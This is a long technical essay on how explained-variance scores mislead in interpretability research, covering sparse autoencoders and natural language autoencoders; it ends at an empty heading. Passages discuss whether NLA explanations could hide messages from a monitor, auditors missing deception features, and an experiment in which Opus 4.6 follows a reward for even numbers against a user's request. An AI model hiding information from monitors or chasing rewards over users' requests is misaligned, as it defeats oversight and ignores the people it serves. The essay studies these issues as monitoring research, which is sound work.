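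Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, agrees with Lewontin that an estimate for one population is a poor substitute for understanding how causes act and interact. But he thinks Lewontin was wrong to call such estimates useless, since they are meaningful if people recognise them for what they are. He also describes how a population can change unexpectedly. For example, a new treatment that patients must manage themselves could make a disease's outcomes more heritable, because inherited traits may affect how well they stick to it.

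These replies work when the question is about the measured population. A breeder who will plant next year's crop in the same fields needs only a local answer, and so does a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method improved reconstruction on a particular corpus. Bourrat's reply also works against anyone who rejects heritability for being local but accepts other causal claims with the same limitation.

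Neither reply helps if the claim leaves out the population. The replies support a local claim such as "This dictionary explains 90% of the variance on Wikipedia articles", but not "We understand 90% of this layer", because the layer also processes everything else users type. Egeland's reply, that whether an estimate holds elsewhere is an empirical question, is more useful here. Geneticists may need years to study another population, but interpretability researchers can run the same dictionary on another corpus in an afternoon.

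### Fixed dictionaries, token positions and layers

Researchers compute an FVE over a set of activations, which they determine by choosing the model, the layer, the corpus, and the token positions to include.

FVE is in one respect even more local than heritability, because geneticists calculate new genotype averages for each population, while an SAE's dictionary stays fixed after training. Suppose someone averages each genotype's height across e1 and e2, and so predicts 7.5 units for every g1 plant and 23.5 for every g2 plant. These predictions have an FVE of 0.87 on the plants used to calculate them. On plants grown at e2 and e3, their average squared error is 46.25 and the variance is 13.25, so their FVE is −2.5. New averages would have an FVE of 0.30. The fall from 0.87 to 0.30 happens because genotype explains less in the new population, and the rest comes from using the old averages.

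Even the length of the passages matters. Delisle and Tan tested one published dictionary for Pythia-160M on text that they had cut into passages of different lengths:

| Tokens per passage | Widest direction's share of variance | FVE | FVE outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 0.976 | 0.806 |
| 512 | 67% | 0.937 | 0.811 |
| 2,049 | 33% | 0.881 | 0.822 |

The overall score falls by almost 10 percentage points, even though reconstruction outside the dominant direction improves slightly. This is probably because massive activations are concentrated near the start of a passage, so longer passages contain proportionally fewer of them. Leaving out the first token of each 128-token passage, or 0.8% of all tokens, raises the unexplained share from 0.024 to 0.040.

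Leaving out a few tokens can raise or lower the score. The negative score for Qwen3-8B came from a dictionary in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection covering every layer of seven Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* does not specify its cutoff for filtering out extreme activations, so Delisle and Tan tried several. For dictionaries with 50 active features, excluding the most extreme 0.8% of activations raised the score at layer 7 from −0.02 to 0.76 and lowered it at layer 30 from 0.93 to 0.72. The layer 7 dictionary reconstructed the extreme activations very badly, whereas the layer 30 dictionary reconstructed them well, and they accounted for most of the variance at layer 30. A cutoff of 10 times the median length excluded these activations at layer 30 and a cutoff of 20 times did not, so the choice between two reasonable cutoffs changed the score by 0.21.

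Papers differ in how they handle unusual positions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* leaves out the first 200 tokens of each passage because earlier work had found them easier to reconstruct. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which studies image models, gives separate figures for all tokens and for outliers. For one model, DINOv2-L, the unexplained share is 11.5% over all tokens and 0.1% for the outliers, so the dictionary does much better on the outliers than on ordinary parts of an image.

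Scores from different layers are also hard to compare. Delisle and Tan measured two Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B, each with about 16,000 features and about 60 active per token. The layer 13 dictionary had an FVE of 0.88, and the layer 22 dictionary had 0.80. Outside the dominant direction, both scored 0.73. Layer 13 scored higher overall because more of its variance was in that direction, which was easy to reconstruct.

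### Scores on unfamiliar text

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages, then scored it on three other kinds of text. They did the same with a published Llama Scope dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Text | Qwen dictionary | Llama dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.719 | 0.672 |
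| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.668 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.551 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.657 |

Russian text lowers the Qwen dictionary's score by 26 percentage points but hardly affects the Llama dictionary's, so no single correction for Russian text would work for every dictionary.

They then trained a small second dictionary, with 1,024 features, on the errors that the Qwen dictionary made on Russian text. Adding its output to the original reconstruction raised the Russian score from 0.455 to 0.725, using about five more active features per token. The score on web pages was 0.719 both before and after, so a researcher who tested only on web pages could not have told which version worked better on Russian. Retraining the whole dictionary on United Nations debates raised its score on those debates to 0.850 but lowered its score on web pages to 0.515.

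A common safeguard is to compute the score on text held out of training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains on 90% of a web corpus and evaluates on the rest. This guards against a dictionary that has merely memorised its training text. But because both parts come from the same corpus, the test can't detect a weakness like the one on Russian.

Conversations with chatbots are another important case, because dictionaries are often trained on web text while many people use models as chat assistants. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two dictionaries for the same layer of a small Qwen chat model, one on web text and the other on real conversations. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens. On conversations, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance and the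 web dictionary explained 75%. On web text, the chat dictionary explained 74% and the web dictionary explained 81%.

The researchers also looked for the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. A single feature from the chat dictionary approximated this direction at least as well as 32 features from the web dictionary. Nobody could have predicted this from a difference of six percentage points in explained variance. The experiment covered one small model with one dictionary per corpus, so the exact numbers may not be typical.

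When developers turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model, both the text and the model change. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the two effects. They trained dictionaries on web text for six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. With the base model unchanged, switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2 to 3 points. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no change, and the researchers suggest this is because Qwen's developers had already trained the base versions on many conversations.

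Features can play different roles in two models even when FVE barely differs between them. Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features most strongly associated with harmful requests in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, and did the same for the chat version. Only five features were on both lists. Some labels that researchers assign by studying a base model may therefore be wrong for the chat model, even though the dictionary reconstructs its activations almost as well.

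*DLM-Scope* compares dictionaries from the original and instruction-tuned versions of Dream, a diffusion language model. In the tuned model, the original version's dictionaries worked about as well as the tuned version's own, except at the deepest layer, where the two sets affected the model's loss differently. The result of a transfer test at one layer may therefore not hold at another.

Training a dictionary on a narrow subject can improve its score on that subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained 15% to 20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries at every level of sparsity. The researchers attribute the gain to the fact that general dictionaries use capacity on frequent, generic patterns. Some of the gain may also come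 from the uniform format of the data, which were mostly multiple-choice exam questions. Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* also uses separate dictionaries for general reasoning and mathematics.

A dictionary's training text can also add features that tell us little about the model. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) warns that dictionaries trained on text unlike the model's own training data often pick up quirks of the dataset, which it calls "Fake Features". To reduce this risk, it trains dictionaries on text the model generated.

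What a feature appears to represent can also vary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of each feature's total activation came from 30 tokens in the vocabulary. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the features got more than half of their activation from those tokens. Such features may be responding to particular words rather than to reasoning. The configurations with the highest and lowest averages used different models and layers as well as different texts, so the difference can't be attributed to the text alone.

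### Why a rare concept may get no entry

Training reduces the average squared error over all tokens, and a dictionary has a limited number of entries. An entry is therefore worth more if its direction is strong or if it occurs often. If a direction has strength s and occurs on a fraction p of tokens, leaving it out adds about

p × s²

to the average squared error. Suppose one concept has a strength of 10 but occurs on only one token in 100,000. Leaving it out adds 0.001. A much weaker pattern, with a strength of 1, occurs on one token in 100, and leaving it out adds 0.01. If there is room for only one of them, training will favour the weak, common pattern.

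The omission also has almost no effect on the score. If the total variance is 100, leaving out the rare concept lowers the FVE by 0.00001. If the concept occurred on every tenth token, leaving it out would lower the FVE by about 0.09. The model may have learned the concept well in either case.

Kissane and colleagues suggest that the refusal feature is missing because harmful requests are rare in web text, although mentions of harm are common. The closest match they found in the web dictionary was a broader feature that responded to words like "bomb" and "terrorists". A feature in the chat dictionary responded mainly at the end of a harmful request.

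Even very large dictionaries have such gaps. O'Neill and colleagues recount that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but in their dictionary of 34 million features, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Koriagin and colleagues call the problem "feature blindness". Researchers can make the dictionary larger or add more examples of the concept to the training text, but to add examples they have to know which concept they are looking for.

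### Which scores can be compared

Two scores are comparable if they come from the same layer of the same model, on the same text, with the same token positions, units and formula. The variance is then the same for both, so the description with the higher score has the smaller squared error. If one dictionary uses more active features per token, its higher score may come from using more features rather than better ones.

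O'Neill and colleagues use another version of the formula, which divides the variance of the error, rather than the average squared error, by the variance of the activations. If a reconstruction is wrong by the same amount in the same direction on every token, its error has no variance, so it scores 1 on their formula. This could matter on unfamiliar text, where a dictionary may be consistently wrong in one direction.

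Fractions of variance explained aren't comparable between models or layers, because the amount of variance and its distribution across directions both change. This applies to the scores of natural-language explanations for different Claude models as well as to SAEs. A researcher can still test whether a method outperforms a particular alternative in each model, and compare how often it does.

Scores for one dictionary on different corpora can reveal a weakness, as they did with Russian. But a score may be lower because the errors are larger or because the text has less variance, so a paper should report both the size of the errors and the variance of the text. Training a second dictionary on the new text also helps. Galichin and colleagues did this for their chat models and found that the base dictionaries left about 9 percentage points more of the variance unexplained than the new ones did.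 The new dictionaries also failed to explain the rest of the variance that the base dictionaries missed.

The score can also be misleading when it is computed on a mixture of different kinds of text. Suppose a dictionary has an average squared error of 20 on web pages, where the variance is 100, and 25 on conversations, where the variance is 50. Its scores are 0.80 and 0.50. In an even mixture, the average error is 22.5. If both kinds of text have the same mean activation, the variance is 75 and the score is 0.70. But if the two means are 20 units apart, each is 10 units from the overall mean, which adds 100 to the variance. The score is then 1 − 22.5/175, or 0.87, which is higher than on either kind of text alone. It is higher because the dictionary captures the difference between web pages and conversations, although it may describe the differences among conversations poorly.

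A paper that reports an FVE should therefore name the model, layer and corpus, and give the passage length, any excluded tokens or cutoffs, the units and the formula. It should also give the average squared error, variance and mean activation separately for each kind of text. Readers can then work out the score for a different mixture of those kinds of text, though they need to run the dictionary again for any kind the paper doesn't include.

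## Whether a dictionary that reconstructs has found the model's features

Even with all those details, a score doesn't test the argument's fourth premise, that people understand what a description reconstructs. For SAEs, this premise depends on each dictionary entry standing for one concept that the model uses. A good reconstruction from a few entries shows that the activations can be compressed into short sums. It may also suggest that the model uses the entries' directions and that a person can say what they mean, but compression alone doesn't establish either.

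Suppose a model has one direction for "dog" and another for "barking", and the two always occur together at equal strength in the researcher's text. A single dictionary entry halfway between them reconstructs both perfectly, and a person might reasonably label it "barking dogs". But later layers may respond to the two directions separately, and the entry will be wrong when a dog isn't barking.

### Artificial activations with known features

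Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Researchers can work around this by training SAEs on artificial activations built from directions they chose themselves.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs also had 3,200 entries, with about 20 active at a time, so each true feature could have had its own entry. For each true feature, the researchers found the entry with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

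When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, one of those three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a dictionary entry with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features could occur in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7% to 9%.

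The SAEs found mainly the most common features. With this range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for slightly more than half of the variance, so a dictionary can score fairly well by learning those and roughly approximating the rest.

Korznikov and colleagues made their features occur independently, which is unrealistic, though they argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog". The dictionaries have only 4,096 entries, because real dictionaries probably have fewer entries than the model has features.

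The Matryoshka design, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation, recovered the features best despite explaining relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit, which picks entries one at a time to fit what remains of the activation, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained even more variance and recovered them less well. The overlap apparently gave it more ways to fit an activation with the wrong directions.

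Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. Similarity here is the average, over all true features, of the similarity to the closest entry:

| Design | Explained variance (20 active) | Similarity (20 active) | Explained variance (100 active) | Similarity (100 active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
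| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka comes last in every column. The two teams measured recovery differently and used their own training settings, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Explained variance ranks the designs in this table almost exactly as similarity does, so it is a good guide to which dictionary is better. But it is a poor measure of how good a dictionary is, since one can score 0.84 with an average similarity of 0.38.

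### Why wrong features can reconstruct better

An SAE can reconstruct activations better with wrong features than with right ones if it has to use too few of them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with 11 active entries learned the true features exactly. With only 5, a trained SAE learned wrong features but had an average squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had an error of 4.88.

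In the dog example, suppose the directions for "dog" and "barking" are at right angles and each feature has strength 1. Both occur in 20% of activations, and "barking" occurs alone in another 10%. The dictionary can use only one entry at a time. If its entries are the two true features, it misses one of them whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.2. If we replace the "barking" entry with one halfway between the two directions, the dictionary reconstructs the pair perfectly but has a squared error of 0.5 when "barking" occurs alone, so its average falls to 0.05. If the dictionary could use two entries at once, the true features would give no error.

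For a real model, nobody knows the right number of active entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number at which the entries' directions overlap least. In Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with about that number were also best at detecting concepts. By that standard, most SAEs in common use have too few active entries. An SAE that started training with too few active entries (2) and ended with the correct number (11) still had many wrong features.

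Another problem is that an entry can miss some cases of the feature it appears to represent, even when the reconstruction is perfect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a Gemma Scope dictionary in which one entry was active on most tokens that start with S. It was not active on the token "short", where an entry for that word was active instead. The "short" entry pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main entry did, but it was about five times as strong on this token, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction.

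The model relied on the S component of the "short" entry. When the researchers removed the whole entry, the model became much less likely to name S as the first letter. When they removed everything in the entry except the S component, there was no significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific entry has absorbed part of the general one.

Absorption happens because SAEs are trained to use few entries. The word "short" always starts with S, so one entry that represents both the word and its first letter gives the same reconstruction as two separate entries. If the number of active entries is fixed, the dictionary can use the spare one for something else, and its FVE goes up. A better reconstruction at the same sparsity can therefore come from less reliable features.

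Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of published ones. An auditor might find an entry that activates on every example of deception they try, but still miss one kind of deception that a more specific entry has absorbed.

### Random directions and random models

Researchers can also compare a trained dictionary with one that had little chance to learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with parts of the dictionary fixed at random values. These are the results for the BatchTopK design at layer 12, with 160 active entries:

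| Dictionary | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how accurately a single dictionary entry can sort texts by a property such as language or profession, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing entries can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

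No single random baseline matches the trained SAE on every test, so Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs. The baseline that comes closest varies by test. Across the models and layers they tried, full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better concept detection in 21 and better causal editing in 20. So explained variance was the test that most consistently separated trained dictionaries from partly random ones.

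The "near random" directions could also have learned a good deal despite their name, because each could move until its cosine similarity to its starting point fell to 0.8. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the starting point, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But the directions fixed at random couldn't learn at all, and they still scored 0.69 on concept detection, close to the trained SAE's 0.72. With over 70,000 entries to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

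The entries in the partly random dictionaries were also easy to describe. In a standard automated test, one language model describes an entry after seeing texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the one with near-random directions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of similar size, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed their activations about as well as SAEs trained on the original models did, and their entries got similar scores on an automated description test.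 The scores were closest in the largest model.

A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the text. A word enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, so an SAE can learn a dictionary entry for that word that is easy to describe. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random list, the description scores fell almost to chance.

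The entries differed between random and trained models in a way the standard scores didn't capture. In the random models, most entries responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They tested only one family of models, and note that earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of chess models found clear differences between trained and random networks.

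### Different dictionaries from the same data

If an SAE found the model's own features, training it again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize their similarity, and counted a match as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared 30% of their entries for one component of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries per dictionary, and 42% for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000.

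The runs may differ because the model has many more features than the dictionary has entries, and each run finds a different sample of them. If each feature had the same 42% chance of turning up in any other run, only about 1% of a dictionary's entries would be missing from all eight other dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained for Pythia. In fact, about 35% were missing. Some entries, mostly the frequently active ones, turned up in every run, and many others turned up only once. A very large number of rare features could produce this pattern, but it also fits Paulo and Belrose's view that there are many useful ways to divide up the same activations.

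Many of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. One, for definite articles and similar words in legal language, had a description that scored 0.91 on an automated test, but the entry's closest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.27. A researcher who reads a single dictionary will miss interpretable features that another run would have found.

Agreement between SAEs rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries and more active entries. Older SAEs that use a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of this older type, had found over 90% of entries shared.

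### How reconstruction relates to other tests

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues found that results on reconstruction and on other tests diverged most for the Matryoshka design. At the usual levels of sparsity, it reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK but did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, concept detection and causal editing. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries improved reconstruction and made individual entries easier to describe, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka.

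Some of the measures behind these results turned out to be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether *SAEBench*'s scores stayed the same when tests were repeated, rose as an SAE trained, and matched the known answers on artificial activations. Two of the five measures on which Matryoshka did best failed several of these checks. Both measure how removing the entries linked to a concept affects classifiers that use the reconstructed activations. With 500 entries removed, scores on both fell as training went on. One also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

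That leaves Matryoshka ahead on concept detection, causal editing and absorption, though Chanin did not check absorption. Chanin also found that reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly and steadily than any other test. This helps explain why researchers use it so much, but a precise measure of reconstruction can still be a poor measure of features. Concept detection has limits too. In Chanin's artificial test, it identified single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE when it could use 16 entries, although the average similarity between entries and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

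### The case for SAE features

SAE users have a good reply to some of these objections. They can test an entry without relying on reconstruction scores, by changing it and seeing what the model does. The "short" experiment did this, and showed both what the entry contained and that the model used it. When Templeton and colleagues strongly amplified an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Results like these are hard to explain if the directions have nothing to do with how the model works.

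But such experiments provide evidence only for the entries that researchers tested, usually a handful out of millions. An entry that mixes two features can also pass. Pushing the model along the direction halfway between "dog" and "barking" would probably make it write about barking dogs. The causal editing test is weaker evidence about single entries, because it searches for a set of entries that produces the desired change. That may be why the partly random dictionaries did well on it.

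A second reply is that many of the failures come from mediocre dictionaries. An explained variance of 0.71 isn't especially high, and the dictionary that scored highest on the artificial benchmark (0.95) also came closest to the true features. SAEs with the right number of active entries recovered the features exactly in *Sparse but Wrong*, and longer training made separate runs agree more.

Better training may therefore fix some of these problems. But larger dictionaries agreed less between runs and usually had more absorption. Better reconstruction will not necessarily remove absorption either, because a dictionary with absorbed features can reconstruct every activation perfectly.

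### What an activation contains and how the model computed it

A dictionary with none of these faults would still describe what the activations at one layer contain, not how the model produced them.

Two networks could use different methods to compute whether an odd number of four switches are on. One could count the switches that are on and check whether the total is odd, while the other could store the answer for each of the 16 combinations. Both could still have identical activations at their last layer, with a single direction for "odd". A dictionary with that one entry would have an FVE of 1 for either network, the network would use the direction, and the direction's label would be correct. But the dictionary would not show which network counts and which looks up the answer.

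If someone added a fifth switch, the counting method would still work, but the stored table would have no entries for the new combinations.

To find the method, researchers have to study how earlier activations produce later ones. They can describe several layers, change an entry in one and see which entries change in the next. They can also train a transcoder, a network similar to an SAE that predicts a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activation. A transcoder comes closer to describing the computation, but it could predict the right output by a different method from the model's. For example, a transcoder that stored all 16 answers would reproduce the counting network's output perfectly.

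## Explanations in plain language: high scores with false statements

A dictionary entry is a direction, and someone still has to work out what it represents. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe each activation in sentences anyone can read, which seems to remove that step, but a reader can understand a sentence without knowing that it is false. People therefore understand what an NLA's description reconstructs only if its sentences are true as well as readable, and an NLA can reach a high FVE even when most of its sentences are false.

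### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer is a complete copy. It receives a fixed prompt asking it to explain an activation, with the activation itself replacing the numbers that would normally represent a placeholder token, and it writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives the passages but not the original text, and a final learned step converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

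A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy writes nonsense, because it hasn't been trained to take an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut passages of text off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The last feature must describe the very end of the passage. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains. This stage produces the initial FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

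The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation h, the reconstructor turns each one into a reconstruction ĥ, and each explanation earns a reward that depends on the reconstruction error:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of explanations that earned higher rewards. The reconstructor continues to train at the same time, with the verbalizer's latest explanations as input and the real activations as targets.

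This reward doesn't require readable English, so the researchers add a penalty based on the KL divergence between the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities and those it had just after the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the penalty as a trade-off between reconstruction and staying close to the initial writing style. Text that only the reconstructor could decipher would be far from that style, so it would be heavily penalized. Neither the warm start nor the penalty involves checking whether a statement is true.

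FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached their final FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 this way. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

### What improves as the score rises

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations on five tasks where they knew what the activation should contain. In one, which Bazzani and Mossing (2026) describe in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks either the right option every time or a wrong option every time, and the explanation should show which. For all three Claude models, performance on the five tasks rose along with FVE during training. Some gains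 were small. On a text-classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

Those tasks don't show that an NLA is the best way to get the information, since a model that read the original text would do well on all of them. Bazzani and Mossing, however, asked Qwen3-8B to guess when a book was written, the native language of an essay's writer, or the age of a blogger. For nearly every wording of the questions, it guessed more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the text. The activations apparently hold information that the model doesn't use when asked for it directly.

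A stricter test checks whether explanations convey more than the general topic. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model had to say who lent the book after reading an explanation of either the right text or the other text in the pair. After the warm start, the judge typically gave the correct answer two to three times as much probability with the right explanation as with the wrong one. A few hundred updates later, the ratio was between 3 and 11. Some of that increase could come from the wrong explanations becoming more misleading, but they can mislead the judge only if they also contain specific information.

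An NLA might get a good score by encoding information in its choice of words, as two people could agree that "splendid" means yes and "excellent" means no. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reordered the passages, paraphrased them or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but a summary also removes information that isn't hidden.

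In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) got a similar result for a published Qwen NLA. When another model paraphrased an explanation, the reconstruction typically moved by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for an unrelated conversation. Shuffling the words moved it by 15%. The reconstructor therefore processes its input largely as ordinary English, in which word order matters more than the choice between synonyms. But about one paraphrase in 20 moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of that distance, and Denamganaï couldn't tell from the text which ones would.

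Some evidence also suggests that true statements earn more reward than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations for Opus 4.6 and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and among false claims, deleting one related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy for checking individual claims. Repetition was a better practical sign, because claims that also appeared in the explanations for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

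### Steering a rhyme

Editing an explanation can change what a model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Throughout the explanation, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added a multiple of the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

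In another experiment, Opus 4.6's instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit added no number words, so it can't have worked just by making the model more likely to repeat a word from the explanation.

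Šekrst and Geld accept these results but think they prove less than they appear to. The difference between the two reconstructions contains the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would if it were told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. We still wouldn't know whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

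The rabbit experiment also supports the reconstructor more than it supports the verbalizer. It shows that the reconstructor can turn the difference between "rabbit" and "mouse" into a direction with a fitting effect on the model. The reconstructor could do this even if most of the explanation were false. Part of it was false, since it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic gives as an example of an invented quotation.

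### False statements in high-scoring explanations

False claims about the text remained about as frequent throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected them to become less frequent, as one would if true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about names or details.

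Lek and colleagues found higher rates in four NLAs Anthropic had released for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations either contradicted the text or were unsupported by it, and these claims took up more than half of the words. But a judge given only the explanations could pick a text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One source text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell as the full name and "Scott Gellell" as the last name. All of these are wrong, but they share some letters with the real name, and a reader could still tell that the text was giving someone's real name.

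In their own training runs on three open models, Lek and colleagues saw the problem get worse as reconstruction improved. They combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index. During training, the correlation between this index and FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Two things that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction requires more false claims.

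The two teams may disagree about the trend because they used different models and judges, but neither found that false claims became rarer. Lek and colleagues' judge received only the text up to the activation and marked a claim as unsupported if that text neither stated nor implied it. Explanations often predict what comes next, so the judge may have marked sensible predictions as unsupported.

FVE and quality also came apart in other ways:

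- Some early runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text while their FVE went on rising.
- Even with the warm start, writing quality declined steadily during training.
- The reward in the main runs included a logarithm of the error. In informal experiments without it, explanations were much better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

The comparison between Claude models supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Opus 4.6's NLA had a lower FVE than either Haiku model's NLA throughout training, but it did best on four of the five tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the comparison was not controlled, because each NLA had its own training budget and settings. Opus is also a more capable model, so its activations may contain more of the relevant information and its verbalizer may be better at expressing it. The result is still a clear reason not to use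 FVE to judge which of two NLAs is more trustworthy when they explain different models.

Even within a single run, better reconstruction doesn't always bring more of the information a researcher wants. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. In the first 100 steps, performance improved on every test. After that, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but the explanations got worse at revealing the period of a book and at naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced these facts with others that help more with reconstruction, since explanations are limited in length.

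### An NLA that learned from false statements

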